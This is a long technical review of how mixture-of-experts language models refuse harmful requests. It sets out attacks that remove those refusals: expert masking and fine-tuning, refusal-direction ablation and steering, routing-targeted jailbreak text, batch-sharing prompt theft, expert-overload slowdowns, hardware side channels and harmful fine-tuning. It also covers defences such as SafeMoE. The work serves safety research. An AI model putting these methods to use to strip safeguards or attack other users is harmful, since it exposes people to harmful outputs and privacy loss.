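*RASET* also tested whether models could stop refusing without any change to the router's weights. The researchers fine-tuned five to eight experts in each of five models and kept all other parameters fixed. The average attack success rate rose from 3.1% to 50.5%, although the first figure counts all harmful answers and the second counts only those that were also coherent and specific. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, fine-tuning the selected experts gave a rate of 61.5%, compared with 8.2% for the same number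 of random experts.

Fine-tuning left the router's weights unchanged but altered some routes, because changing an expert changes the vectors that later routers receive. On coding and translation requests, the tuned and original models shared just over seven of eight experts. On harmful requests, they shared 5.66. *RASET* describes this as largely preserved routing, and it is well above the overlap of 2.93 between coding and translation requests. It is also close to the overlap between refusals of two different requests, which ranged from 5.34 to 6.71.

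A further test suggests that these shifts were not the main reason the models stopped refusing. In three of the models, the researchers penalised changes in routing during fine-tuning. This defence lowered the average attack success rate from 61.2% to 46.2%, so most of the effect remained.

These results show that changing a few experts is enough to make a model comply, which the first account does not predict. But those experts may not have produced the refusal originally. Fine-tuning could have made them add a compliance signal that outweighs a refusal signal from attention or other experts.

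### The refusal direction

The second account needs some way for a model to represent refusal without using the route. Research on dense models offers one, which the previous section mentioned briefly. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues compared the vectors inside chat models for harmful and harmless requests and calculated the difference between the two averages:

r = average h for harmful requests − average h for harmless requests

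Here h is a token's vector at a chosen layer. Researchers call the difference r the refusal direction. After scaling r to length 1, they can take its dot product with any other vector to measure how strongly that vector points towards refusal.

In a toy example with two numbers per vector, the harmful average is (5, 2) and the harmless average is (1, 2). Their difference is (4, 0), which scales to a refusal direction of (1, 0). A request with the vector (4, 3) has a refusal component of 4, close to the harmful average's 5. A request with the vector (1, 7) has a component of 1, the same as the harmless average, so it looks harmless despite its unusual second number.

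Removing this component as the model runs suppresses most refusals. Arditi and colleagues showed this in 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, according to *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (Shi, Chen and Shen, 2026). Later work suggests that explaining refusal with one direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found several distinct directions that gave the same refusal rate but made models refuse in different styles.

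A refusal direction can have almost no effect on a router. The router computes one score per expert, and each score depends on a single direction in the token's vector. Mixtral's vectors have 4,096 entries, and each of its routers scores eight experts, so a router responds to at most eight directions. The vector can change along the other 4,088 without altering the scores. The experts receive the whole vector, so they can respond to a refusal signal that doesn't affect which experts are chosen.

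Zhang and colleagues tested whether changes to a model that don't affect its routers can stop it from refusing. They steered six mixture-of-experts models by adding fixed vectors to the models' internal vectors during processing. They chose vectors that left the router's scores unchanged in the layers they altered, and corrected for shifts in the scores in some later layers. The average attack success rate was 53.3%, so the models often complied while largely keeping their usual routes.

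They also found that changes in routing could hinder compliance. Four existing steering methods had an average success rate of 9.5% on Mixtral, which rose to 51.8% when the researchers made the model keep its original experts. If compliance required different experts, keeping the original ones should have lowered the success rate.

Marbut and colleagues had no such difficulty with Mixtral, reaching attack success rates of 77% to 92% by subtracting a refusal direction without holding the routing fixed. The two studies used different directions and judges, and it is unclear which difference matters most. Zhang and colleagues belong to the group that developed *RASET* and rely on the same three routing comparisons, so their paper does not confirm those comparisons independently.

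### How much the experts and attention contribute

If refusal does not depend on the route, it could come from the experts, from attention or from both. In Marbut and colleagues' tests, described in the previous section, a direction from one expert recovered an average of 54% of the full effect at the location that worked best for the whole layer. Directions from all the active experts there recovered only 61%.

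The rest of the effect probably comes from what attention and earlier layers have already added to the vector. The experts add to that vector but do not replace it.

In Mixtral, the experts' share depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's request. A direction from one expert at the fixed location recovered 49% of the full effect with no system prompt, 9% with a short instruction to refuse harmful requests, and 1% with a longer safety prompt. In OLMoE, the corresponding direction recovered at least 95% in all three cases. Marbut and colleagues suggest that experts hold the refusal behaviour learned in training, while attention adds refusal based on instructions in the prompt, but they did not isolate attention to test this.

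Marbut and colleagues found that routing did not reliably predict which experts' directions would suppress refusal. They measured the difference between how often the router ranked each expert first on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Across three models and three system prompts, the correlation between this difference and how well the expert's direction suppressed refusal ranged from −0.35 to 0.32. Directions from experts with large routing differences worked better than those from randomly chosen experts in GPT-OSS-20B, but not in OLMoE or Mixtral. In Mixtral with the short safety prompt, their average attack success rate was 4%, compared with 21% for directions from randomly chosen experts.

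Counting only the first-ranked expert may have understated how informative the routing is. In GPT-OSS-20B, the first of the four active experts has only about 1.1 times the weight of the fourth, so rank is a poor guide to how much each expert contributes.

Shi and colleagues measured the contributions of different parts of a much larger model, GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion parameters and 288 routed experts in most layers. They divided the parts that write to a token's vector into three groups: attention, the routed experts, and the feed-forward networks that process every token (the shared experts and the dense networks in the first three layers). They removed the refusal direction from the output of each group and each combination of groups, and sent the model 256 harmful requests.

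| Where they removed the direction | Refusal rate | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 94.9% | – |
| Dense and shared networks | 93.4% | 1.6 |
| Attention | 91.0% | 3.9 |
| Attention, dense and shared networks | 88.3% | 6.6 |
| Routed experts | 80.1% | 14.8 |
| Routed experts, dense and shared networks | 65.4% | 29.5 |
| Routed experts and attention | 40.8% | 54.1 |
| All three groups | 17.3% | 77.6 |

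The routed experts had the largest effect of any single group, but the falls from changing each of the three groups separately add up to only 20.3 points. Nearly three quarters of the 77.6-point fall appeared only when the researchers changed several groups together. The falls are based on unrounded rates.

This could happen if the groups are redundant. Suppose a model refuses whenever the refusal component of a vector is above 1, attention contributes 2 to that component, and the routed experts contribute 3. Removing either contribution leaves the component above 1, so the model still refuses. It complies only if both are removed. A small effect from removing one group's contribution therefore does not mean that the group contributes little.

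Shi and colleagues also used Shapley values to divide the total effect among the groups. This method averages each group's added effect over every order in which the groups could be changed. It assigns 54% of the effect to the routed experts, 32% to attention and 14% to the dense and shared networks. They warn that these shares depend on the accounting method and do not show where refusal is located in the model. The result also comes from only one model and one direction.

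Removing the direction from attention as well as from the routed experts lowered the refusal rate from 80.1% to 40.8%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the route alone decides whether a model refuses, because attention processes every token whatever the router chooses. The routers were not edited, but they received the altered vectors as input, so some routes may have changed.

### Why a different route can still stop a refusal

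The second account is compatible with the finding that changing the route makes models comply. The four-expert layer from the first section can show why. Suppose the router sends a harmful request and a harmless one on the same topic to experts 1 and 2, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27 both times. For the harmful request, the experts' outputs have refusal components of 2 and 1:

0.73 × 2 + 0.27 × 1 = 1.73

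For the harmless request, the components are −1 and 0, so the layer's total is −0.73. The layer clearly separates the two requests, even though the router's choice doesn't distinguish them.

Now suppose a researcher forces the harmful request through experts 3 and 4, whose outputs have refusal components of 0.2 and −1. Their router scores of 0.5 and −1.0 give weights of 0.82 and 0.18:

0.82 × 0.2 + 0.18 × (−1) = −0.02

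The refusal signal from this layer has disappeared. The router did not distinguish between the requests, but changing its choice removed the experts that did. Masking experts, as in the previous section, can reduce refusals for the same reason.

The altered vector then enters the later layers, which may handle it less reliably. On ordinary text, models tolerate a good deal of alteration. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed the seven highest-weighted of the eight active experts from one layer of OLMoE at a time. In five of the six layers tested, the average increase in prediction error was equivalent to reducing the correct next token's probability by 8% or less. In the last layer, the equivalent reduction was about 35%, mostly because of large errors on a minority of tokens.

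Refusal might be more fragile than ordinary prediction, because changing the first word of a reply can turn a refusal into an answer. But the control in *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety* suggests that losing the usual experts is often not enough to stop a model refusing. Random replacements also took most of the usual experts out of the altered layers, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite still refused most requests. The replacements that worked may have added a signal in favour of agreeing, as expert 4 does in the example. This would not be surprising, because Jiang and colleagues selected them for making agreeing words more likely.

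### Observations that neither account fully explains

The first account does not explain why models can stop refusing when researchers change the experts but not the router, or why steering worked better on Mixtral when the routing stayed fixed. It also leaves out attention. A weaker version, in which only a few routing choices near the end of the prompt matter, would fit the three *RASET* comparisons, because such choices would not show up in their averages. To test it, researchers would need to record the route the model naturally uses for a disguised request it answers, then impose that route on the plain version it refuses. None of these studies did this. In *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety*, the researchers imposed routes of their own, so the results do not show that a model ever takes those routes by itself.

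The second account does not easily explain why changing so little of the route is enough to weaken refusal. JailbreakBench covers ten categories of harm, and the same replacements in five layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite produced harmful answers to 79% of the benchmark's requests. If refusal came from whichever experts suited each topic, with attention and shared experts also contributing, the unchanged layers should have preserved more of it. The account also does not explain why routing differences helped to find effective refusal directions in GPT-OSS-20B but not in the other two models.

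Reasoning models are a problem for both accounts because part of their refusal can depend on the text they write before answering. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that steering alone made such models comply with 39% to 43% of harmful requests. When the researchers also replaced the original reasoning with text the model had written while steered, compliance rose to 94%. With steering turned off, the substituted reasoning still produced 48% compliance. Once a model has written such reasoning, attention can draw on it for every later token, whichever experts the router picks for that token. Marbut and colleagues made GPT-OSS-20B skip its reasoning and answer directly, so their results for that model may not describe how it refuses in normal use.

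## Can someone without the weights exploit the routing?

Someone without the weights can exploit the routing to a limited extent. Attackers can use an open-weight model to craft text that makes that model, and others built from it, comply with harmful requests much more often. Against hosted services, such text has raised the success rate of an existing jailbreak by only about five percentage points. It is unclear how much routing contributes to even the larger effects. Users whose requests share a server could alter one another's answers, but only under settings that current serving software does not appear to use. Anyone who can send text can slow a service down by overloading a few experts, but this does not make the model answer harmful requests.

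### Different experts under jailbreaks

*SAFEX* found that the most active experts for plain harmful requests differed noticeably from those for disguised versions of the same requests. In Mixtral, expert activity also became more uneven under jailbreaks. *SAFEX* describes a jailbreak as activating entirely different experts, after which the model produces an unsafe answer.

Compliance could instead be causing the change in expert activity. The activity counts include the reply, and a harmful answer has different text from a refusal and is usually longer. Suppose an expert processes half of the tokens in a refusal and 10% of the tokens in any request or other reply. If the model answers a 40-token request with a 20-token refusal, the expert processes 4 + 10 = 14 of 60 tokens, or 23%. If a disguised request of the same length gets a 400-token answer, the expert processes 4 + 40 = 44 of 440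 tokens, or 10%. Its activity more than halves because the model complied, even though it was equally active on both requests.

Counting only the request's tokens would solve this problem, but a disguise would still change the request's wording and therefore the vectors that the routers receive. The routers might respond to a fictional setting or an odd phrase while the refusal fails for a separate reason. The results in *SAFEX* suggest this, because the activity patterns for harmless requests resembled those for plain harmful requests. Models normally answer harmless requests and refuse plain harmful ones, so these patterns should also have differed if a change of experts determined whether a model answers or refuses.

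Researchers could apply the same disguises to harmless requests and see whether the routes shift as far. They could also rerun a successful jailbreak while restricting the model to the experts it uses for the undisguised request. If the model still complied, the change of route would be a by-product of the disguise.

### Text prepared on an open model

Two papers from May 2026 describe attempts to change a model's routes through its input. Both attacks require white-box access to an open-weight model to prepare the text, but afterwards the attacker only needs to be able to send text. The attacker therefore needs some model's weights, though not necessarily the target's. If a provider hosts a model that anyone can download, the attacker can prepare the text on an identical copy.

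Xu, Belguith and colleagues (2026), in *RouteHijack*, first tested their attack on the same models they used to prepare it. They sent StrongREJECT's 313 requests to seven models and judged the answers with two safety classifiers and a human check. The table gives attack success rates for plain requests, their attack, and GCG, an automated attack from 2023 developed on dense models.

| Model | Plain requests | GCG | *RouteHijack* |
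|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (July 2025 version) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 3.2% | 6.2% | 34.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.6% | 32.3% | 75.1% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4.2% | 21.1% | 87.2% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 19.8% | 78.6% | 89.1% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 2.6% | 8.0% | 72.2% |
| Pangu-Pro-MoE | 5.2% | 7.4% | 55.9% |
| Average | 7.1% | 21.9% | 69.3% |

The attack did little damage to the models' general ability. Adding the same text to ordinary test questions lowered the average score over five tests by 1.3 points.

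GCG is only one possible comparison, and its results depend heavily on how researchers run it. Fei, He and colleagues (2026), in *MISROUTER*, ran it on five of the same models and got 63.3% on Qwen1.5-MoE and 46.7% on Phi-3.5-MoE, but only 10.0% on Mixtral. They also tested three jailbreaks that require no access to any model's weights, a kind that *RouteHijack* did not test. The best of these averaged 41.0% on the five models, compared with 71.3% for *RouteHijack*. The two papers judged responses differently, and Fei and colleagues' figures are consistent with a sample of only 60 StrongREJECT requests, but a 30-point gap is probably too large for those differences to explain.

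### Transfer to other models

Xu and colleagues also used their prepared text, unchanged, on five related models. The average attack success rate rose from 27.7% to 61.2%. In a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that reasons before answering, it rose from 0.6% to 27.8%, and in a version of Qwen1.5-MoE fine-tuned for general knowledge, from 18.5% to 83.3%. They then presented the request and the added text as a picture to three models that accept images, and the average rate rose from 2.5% to 38.7%.

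These tests show that the prepared text can work on related models, but not that it works better on them than an ordinary jailbreak. Fei and colleagues tested two of the same five models with FFA, one of the three jailbreaks that require no weights. FFA succeeded on 88% and 98% of AdvBench requests, whereas *RouteHijack* reached 41.7% and 83.3% on StrongREJECT. All the models in Xu and colleagues' transfer tests also have public weights, so the results do not show how well the attack would work against a closed service.

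Fei and colleagues tested six hosted services from five developers. For each service, they prepared their text on an open model from the same developer. The table compares their own attack with FFA and with a combination of the two. Each figure is an average over six models, calculated from the paper's results.

| Target | Requests | FFA | *MISROUTER* | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The open models used for preparation | StrongREJECT | 33.1% | 37.8% | 57.2% |
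| Fine-tuned versions of those models | AdvBench | 47.0% | 38.0% | 68.7% |
| Hosted services | AdvBench | 35.0% | 4.3% | 42.0% |
| Hosted services | StrongREJECT | 35.3% | 3.3% | 37.8% |

Adding the attack to FFA raised the success rate by more than 20 points on the open models and their fine-tuned versions, but by only 7.0 and 2.5 points on the hosted services. Used alone, the attack hardly worked on the services. The paper's summary gives a larger rise, from 20.8% to 39.7%, because it compares the combined attack with the average of four existing attacks, including GCG, which almost never succeeded on a hosted service. Compared with FFA alone, the rise is from about 35% to about 40%.

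The weak transfer does not show that hosted services are safe from this kind of attack, because some of the stand-in models were poor. For Mistral Large 3, Fei and colleagues prepared the text on Mixtral 8x7B, which is two years older and less than a tenth of the size. A more closely related model might have worked better. Filters on the services may also have lowered the success rate.

### Was it the routing?

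Xu and colleagues identified some experts as more active in refusals and others as more active in harmful answers. They checked whether their text shifted the routing from the first set to the second. At the last token of the prompt, just before the model's reply, the total probability the routers assigned to the refusal-associated experts fell by an average of 28.8%.

The size of this shift did not predict the attack's success well. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the probability fell by 65.7% and the attack succeeded 70.6% of the time, while in Hunyuan-A13B it rose by 4.6% and the attack succeeded 72.2% of the time. Across the seven models, the correlation between the fall and the success rate is about 0.25. Xu and colleagues suggest that Hunyuan's routing shifted later, once the model had begun to comply. That is plausible, but it would mean that the shift was, at least at first, a result of compliance.

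They also measured routing during the answers, where the refusal-associated experts were 23.4% less active on average and the second set was 22.9% more active. This result is partly circular because they had chosen the second set for being more active in harmful answers, so a model that wrote harmful answers for any reason would use those experts more.

*RouteHijack* also makes refusal words less likely, which is unrelated to routing. Without this element, the average attack success rate dropped from 69.3% to 29.1%. Xu and colleagues do not report a test of this element alone, so its share of the effect is unknown. The attack targeted the top fifth of all experts on each list, and when Xu and colleagues limited it to the top tenth, the average success rate was 17.0%. These results do not support the idea that refusal depends on only a few experts.

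*MISROUTER* separates the effect of changing the routing from that of a conventional attack more clearly, though only on Qwen1.5-MoE. Text designed only to change the routing succeeded on 21.7% of StrongREJECT requests, text designed only to produce a harmful reply on 63.3%, and text designed for both on 80.0%. The ranking was the same on AdvBench. Changing the routing therefore seems to make a conventional attack more successful, but most of the success does not require it.

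Even that addition may not come from the change in routing itself. Fei and colleagues scored how strongly each prompt's routing favoured refusal-associated experts over the others. Plain StrongREJECT requests scored 3.93 on Qwen1.5-MoE, and the paper's attack lowered this to 3.86. An existing jailbreak called Jailbroken, which was not designed to affect routing, lowered it to 3.47 but succeeded less often, at 51.7%. If routing determined the outcome, the larger shift should have produced harmful answers more often.

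Fei and colleagues describe all six hosted targets as mixture-of-experts models, but one of them, Microsoft's Phi-4, is dense and so serves as an accidental control. Adding their text to FFA raised the attack success rate against Phi-4 on AdvBench from 0% to 10%. Phi-4 has no router, so the text must have worked there in some other way. The difference is only about five requests, but the gains on most of the other services were no larger.

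### When requests share an expert

An attacker might also exploit how a server handles other people's requests. To use its hardware efficiently, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch. In a dense model, each request's computation is separate from the others, apart from rounding. In some mixture-of-experts systems it is not, because each expert has a capacity, a maximum number of tokens that it will process from one batch:

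capacity = tokens in the batch × experts per token ÷ number of experts

Designers often multiply this by a factor above 1 to leave slack. With eight tokens, four experts, one expert per token and no slack, each expert has room for two tokens.

Suppose user A's request supplies the first four tokens and user B's the last four. The router picks these experts:

| User | First token | Second token | Third token | Fourth token |
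|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Expert 1 | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
| B | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |

When B's first token reaches expert 1, A's tokens have already taken both places. The system may drop B's token, so that no expert processes it and its vector passes unchanged from attention to the next layer. Or it may reroute the token to an expert with room, here expert 4. If A's text had used expert 1 only once, there would have been room for B's token. B's answer can therefore depend on what A wrote and whose tokens came first.

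Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, showed that an attacker can use this dependence to change a model's output for another user. They call the experiment a proof of concept in a toy setting. Mixtral has no capacity limit by default, so they added one, and they assumed that the attacker controlled the rest of the batch and its order.

Later that year, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, used a similar dependence to read another user's message. They recovered 996 of 1,000 messages in full, using about 100 queries per token on average. They needed only two queries to confirm a message they had already guessed.

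The test conditions were far from those of a real service. The messages were single common English words, which Yona and colleagues split into one token per letter. They used only the first two layers of Mixtral and rounded the router's weights to make ties between tokens more likely. They replaced the usual routing with expert-choice routing, in which each expert picks a fixed number of tokens from the whole batch. The attacker needed a copy of the weights, control over where each request sat in the batch, and a victim whose message repeatedly appeared alongside the attacker's requests. The researchers present these as simplifying assumptions for a first study of a new kind of weakness.

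### Whether current systems meet those assumptions

The evidence suggests that common systems are not vulnerable to either 2024 attack. *RepetitionCurse* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that mixture-of-experts models run without explicit load-balancing constraints after training. When too many tokens are routed to one expert, it processes all of them while the rest of the hardware waits. Both attacks rely on tokens losing their places, which does not happen here. All 13 models tested also use top-k routing, in which a token's experts do not depend on the other tokens in the batch.

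An attacker would also struggle to control the batch, since servers now add and remove requests continuously as they arrive and finish. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, ran his own server to study the effect of neighbouring requests, and could confirm that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. An outside customer would have far less control. But providers seldom publish their full serving configurations, so a private system might still cap the number of tokens each expert accepts.

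### Overload

Without a cap, an attacker can cause delays instead, because a layer has to wait for the busiest of the chips holding its experts. Huang and colleagues found that an attacker who can only send text can concentrate tokens on a few experts, which slows the response for everyone in the batch.

The worst case depends on how many of the chosen experts can sit on one chip. With M chips, k experts per token and E experts on each chip, the busiest chip's load can exceed its fair share by a factor of

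min(k, E) ÷ (k ÷ M)

Mixtral has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. On eight chips, each chip holds one expert per layer, so the busiest chip can get up to 1 ÷ (2 ÷ 8) = 4 times the average load. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses eight, so each chip holds 16. All eight chosen experts could be on the same chip, which would then get 8 ÷ (8 ÷ 8) = 8 times the average load.

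Actual delays are smaller, partly because the attacker cannot choose which experts become busy or see where they are. On servers with eight graphics processors, Huang and colleagues increased the time before the first token by 20% to 148%. The share of requests that missed a response-time target rose from the normal 1% to between 1.4% and 13.6%. Spreading the experts over more chips made the models more vulnerable. Some providers move experts between chips to even out the load, but according to the paper they do this only about every ten minutes, which leaves time for an attack.

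This attack has the fewest requirements of any in this section, since it needs neither the model's weights nor control over the batch. It affects the service's availability but doesn't change what the model will say.

### Leakage through the hardware

Routing can also reveal information to someone who monitors the hardware, because the choice of experts depends on the text and leaves traces in memory and processor activity. *MoEcho* (2025) used such traces to infer users' prompts and reconstruct the model's responses. Collecting them slowed the model by 1.2% to 7.9%, depending on the type of trace, which is too little for the victim to notice easily, according to the paper.

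The attacker in *MoEcho* shares a physical machine with the victim and has studied the same model's behaviour beforehand. A customer who only sends text to a hosted service is not in this position, but another tenant of the same cloud machine might be, so the risk depends on how the provider separates its customers. Like overload, this is a weakness of the architecture that does not directly affect refusal.

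### Refusals that change with the batch

Batching also affects safety tests without an attacker. Under a capacity limit, a model's refusal rate would depend partly on which requests the tester sent together. Harmful requests from a test set are more alike than ordinary traffic, so they might overload the same experts and have more tokens dropped. A model could then refuse a request sent alone but answer it in a batch, or the reverse, and a tester who tried only one arrangement would miss the difference.

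Without a capacity limit, rounding is the only remaining way the batch can influence the output. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on the size of the batch. The output can change even with greedy decoding, because a tiny difference can change which token is most likely.

Kadadekar found that, in three small models, 0.51% of automatically scored safety results changed with the batch, compared with 0.14% of results on tests of general ability. He reviewed 63 of the changes by hand and judged only 17 to be genuine, because many were reworded refusals. The corrected rate is about 0.16%, or roughly one changed answer in every two runs of StrongREJECT.

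When he extended the test to 15 models, the rate before any such correction ranged from 0% to 2.39%. Safety results were no more likely to change than other results, and changes towards refusal outnumbered changes towards compliance by 159 to 81. A separate experiment varied which other requests were present and found no overall effect, although it could have missed one smaller than 4.7 points. Of the 31 refusals or answers that changed, 28 changed in the unsafe direction.

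The effect could be larger in a mixture-of-experts model, because top-k routing can turn a rounding difference into a change of expert. In the 16-bit format that Kadadekar used, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart. If two experts' scores are closer than that, rounding can decide which one processes the token, and the two experts may compute quite different things. How often this changes a refusal is unknown. When Potraghloo and colleagues reran mixture-of-experts models with the requests in a different order, the attack success rate changed by at most 2.75 points, which suggests that the effect on overall rates is small. Individual answers could still change in both directions and cancel out.

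Serving software can remove this source of variation. Kadadekar reran 55 cases in which batching had appeared to change the result. Of these, 22 changed again under the standard version of vLLM, a widely used serving program, and none changed under a setting that makes the arithmetic independent of the batch. The three models tested were dense, so confirming that the setting also stabilises the choice of experts would require repeating the test on a mixture-of-experts model. The setting could not help under a capacity limit, where a token's path depends on the other tokens in the batch even if the arithmetic is exact.

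## What happens to safety when the weights are changed?

Changing a model's weights can remove most of its refusals. In one set of tests, eight mixture-of-experts models gave harmful answers to at most 7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, and to between 37% and 84% after fine-tuning that included 500 harmful examples. Fine-tuning for harmless purposes sometimes weakens refusal too, although it had no effect on several models. A company that runs the fine-tuning itself can prevent most of the loss, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune without that protection, or plant a hidden trigger and pass the model on.

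### Fine-tuning for harmless purposes

Companies and hobbyists often fine-tune open-weight models, training them further on examples of a particular kind of work. Wu and colleagues measured how often such derivatives gave harmful answers to StrongREJECT's requests. They then silenced the neurons they had linked to refusal in a related model, without searching for new ones in the derivative. The table gives attack success rates for six derivatives.

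| Derivative adapted for | Related chat model | Chat model | Derivative | Derivative, neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | GPT-OSS-20B | 1.6% | 0.9% | 73.2% |
| Marketing | GPT-OSS-20B | 1.6% | 0.0% | 84.0% |
| Italian | GPT-OSS-20B | 1.6% | 0.0% | 82.4% |
| Human preferences | Mixtral 8x7B | 12.5% | 24.9% | 45.0% |
| General knowledge | Qwen1.5-MoE | 5.1% | 17.9% | 66.1% |
| Code | Qwen1.5-MoE | 5.1% | 88.9% | 91.2% |

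(For the general-knowledge model, the paper's table and text differ slightly. The figures here are from the text, which fits the reported averages better.)

The code model gave harmful answers to 88.9% of the 313 requests (about 278), compared with 5.1% (about 16) for Alibaba's chat model. This difference is too large to be due to chance. Wu and colleagues suggest that training on code and reasoning changed how the model generates text and overwrote the activity that refusal depends on.

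The comparison cannot confirm this, because the code model may never have had the chat model's safety training. Alibaba also published the pretrained version of Qwen1.5-MoE, and some people fine-tune that instead. FriendliAI, a model-hosting company, lists one such model. A code model made this way would have had few refusals to lose. Wu and colleagues group each derivative with the model that supplied the neurons, which is not always its parent. For example, they list the original Qwen3-30B-A3B under the later July 2025 version. Silencing the neurons raised the code model's rate only to 91.2%, but that would happen whether the model had lost its refusals or never had them.

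Even if the chat model was the parent, the result would not show that mixture-of-experts models are especially fragile. Earlier research found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal in dense models too, and Wu and colleagues did not give a dense model the same training. They conclude only that the modular structure does not protect a model from this weakening.

The GPT-OSS derivatives kept their refusals, and the last column suggests that these still depend on largely the same neurons. Silencing the selected neurons gave an attack success rate of 80.2% in GPT-OSS-20B and between 73.2% and 84.0% in its three derivatives. If fine-tuning had moved refusal to other neurons, silencing the original ones should have had much less effect. Kimi-VL, a model that accepts images, showed a similar pattern. Silencing neurons found in its standard version raised the rate from 16.8% to 54.0%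 in one reasoning version and from 10.8% to 57.8% in another. Someone who finds a weakness in a popular open model may therefore be able to exploit it in many of its derivatives.

### How fine-tuning can change the route

In *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned safety-trained models themselves, so they knew each model's parent, and tested the models during training. They argue that fine-tuning weakens refusal by sending harmful requests to different experts than before.

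Fine-tuning can do this by changing the router itself, or by changing earlier layers, which alters the vectors that reach the router. In the four-expert layer from the first section, the router's scores were 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and the layer used experts 1 and 2. If fine-tuning raises expert 3's score to 1.1, expert 3 replaces expert 2, and experts 1 and 3 get weights of 0.71 and 0.29. With the refusal components from the later example (2, 1 and 0.2 for the first three experts), the layer's refusal signal falls from 1.73 to 1.48. One such change has little effect, but similar changes in many layers could add up.

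To measure the shift, Kim and colleagues compare the routing weights for the last token of a harmful request before and after fine-tuning:

drift = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the weight the original model's router gives to expert i, and qᵢ is the weight after fine-tuning. The drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of weights. It is zero if the weights have not changed, and it counts changes most heavily for the experts the original model favoured. In a layer with two experts, a change from weights of 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.70 and 0.30 gives a drift of 0.002, while swapping the original weights gives 0.46.

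Kim and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on each of two datasets. One had about 5,500 harmless instruction-following examples. The other had 5,000 conversation-summarising examples, with 500 harmful examples mixed in. The drift and the share of harmful requests that the models answered grew during training on both datasets, but much more on the one with harmful examples. In OLMoE, the later layers drifted most.

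Routing drift and harmful answers were strongly correlated across training checkpoints. But both increase as training goes on, which weakens the evidence that drift caused the harmful answers. Another change, such as the loss of the refusal direction in the models' internal vectors, could have caused them instead.

### A penalty on changed routes

Kim and colleagues built a defence on their explanation and called it SafeMoE. (The machine-learning conference ICLR published the paper in 2026 as *SafeMoE*.) They designed it for services that let customers fine-tune a hosted model by uploading examples. A customer can slip harmful examples into the upload, but the provider controls the training and can add a term to its objective:

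objective = error on the customer's examples + average drift on harmful requests

The average covers all layers and 100 harmful requests that the provider supplies. The provider needs no example refusals, because the penalty compares only the routing.

Before computing the drift, SafeMoE divides the router's scores by a number called the temperature, τ. The four scores in the example give expert 1 a weight of 0.61 when τ = 1 and 0.84 when τ = 0.5. A low temperature therefore concentrates the penalty on the experts that the original model ranked highest. For each model, the researchers chose the lowest temperature that reduced accuracy on the customer's task by no more than 1%.

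Because computing both parts of the objective at every step would be slow, SafeMoE runs ordinary fine-tuning and corrects the routing at intervals, by default once per pass through the customer's data. It computes the original model's routes once, at the start. For OLMoE, the method added 2.1% to the training time.

The table shows how many of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests received an answer that the safety classifier Llama Guard 4 labelled unsafe. The first three models were fine-tuned on the mixture of summaries and harmful examples. The other five were fine-tuned on only 500 harmful examples, which is a stronger attack.

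| Model | Original | After fine-tuning | With SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0 | 62 | 5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 | 49 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0 | 70 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2 | 84 | 7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 67 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 | 83 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7 | 79 | 3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7 | 78 | 8 |

SafeMoE was least effective on OLMoE when the customer's task was writing database queries. Fine-tuning raised the model's count to 64, and SafeMoE reduced it only to 17. On a second set of harmful requests, SafeMoE cut the rate from 79.7% to 6.3% for OLMoE, from 33.0% to 10.0% for Qwen1.5-MoE and from 83.0% to 3.3% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Both sets contain plainly worded requests, so these results do not show whether the models kept their resistance to jailbreaks.

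The defence would hardly affect the customer. With it, the three smaller models scored at most one point lower on the two tasks than after ordinary fine-tuning. In the larger models, the penalty sometimes protected general ability as well. Fine-tuning on harmful examples cut Mixtral 8x22B's score on a broad test of knowledge from 78.9% to 66.5%, but only to 78.4% with SafeMoE. The penalty helped GPT-OSS-20B much less, as its score fell from 85.4% to 77.5% without the penalty and to 79.6% with it.

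Kim and colleagues also tried four defences that other researchers had designed for dense models. The simplest adds safe examples to the customer's data. With the summarising task, it left 46 harmful answers in OLMoE, 25 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 11 in Qwen1.5-MoE. This method ignores the routing, and it prevented over three quarters of the harmful answers in one model and about a quarter in another.

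### Is it the routing that protects the model?

SafeMoE's results look like strong support for the idea that the router decides whether a model refuses, although most of the evidence in an earlier section counted against it. Kim and colleagues cite a test in which fine-tuning could change all of OLMoE's weights, including every expert's. The penalty covered only the routing, yet harmful answers fell from 58 to 2. The penalty also applies only at the last token of the request, just before the model replies. This fits the weaker version of the routing account, in which a few routing choices near the end of the prompt matter most.

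But the penalty may, as a side effect, preserve the refusal direction as well as the routes. To keep every router's scores close to their original values, training also has to keep the vectors entering the routers similar, at least along the directions the routers respond to. The steering experiments in *RARE* are a reason to take this possibility seriously, because they made models comply while largely keeping their usual routes.

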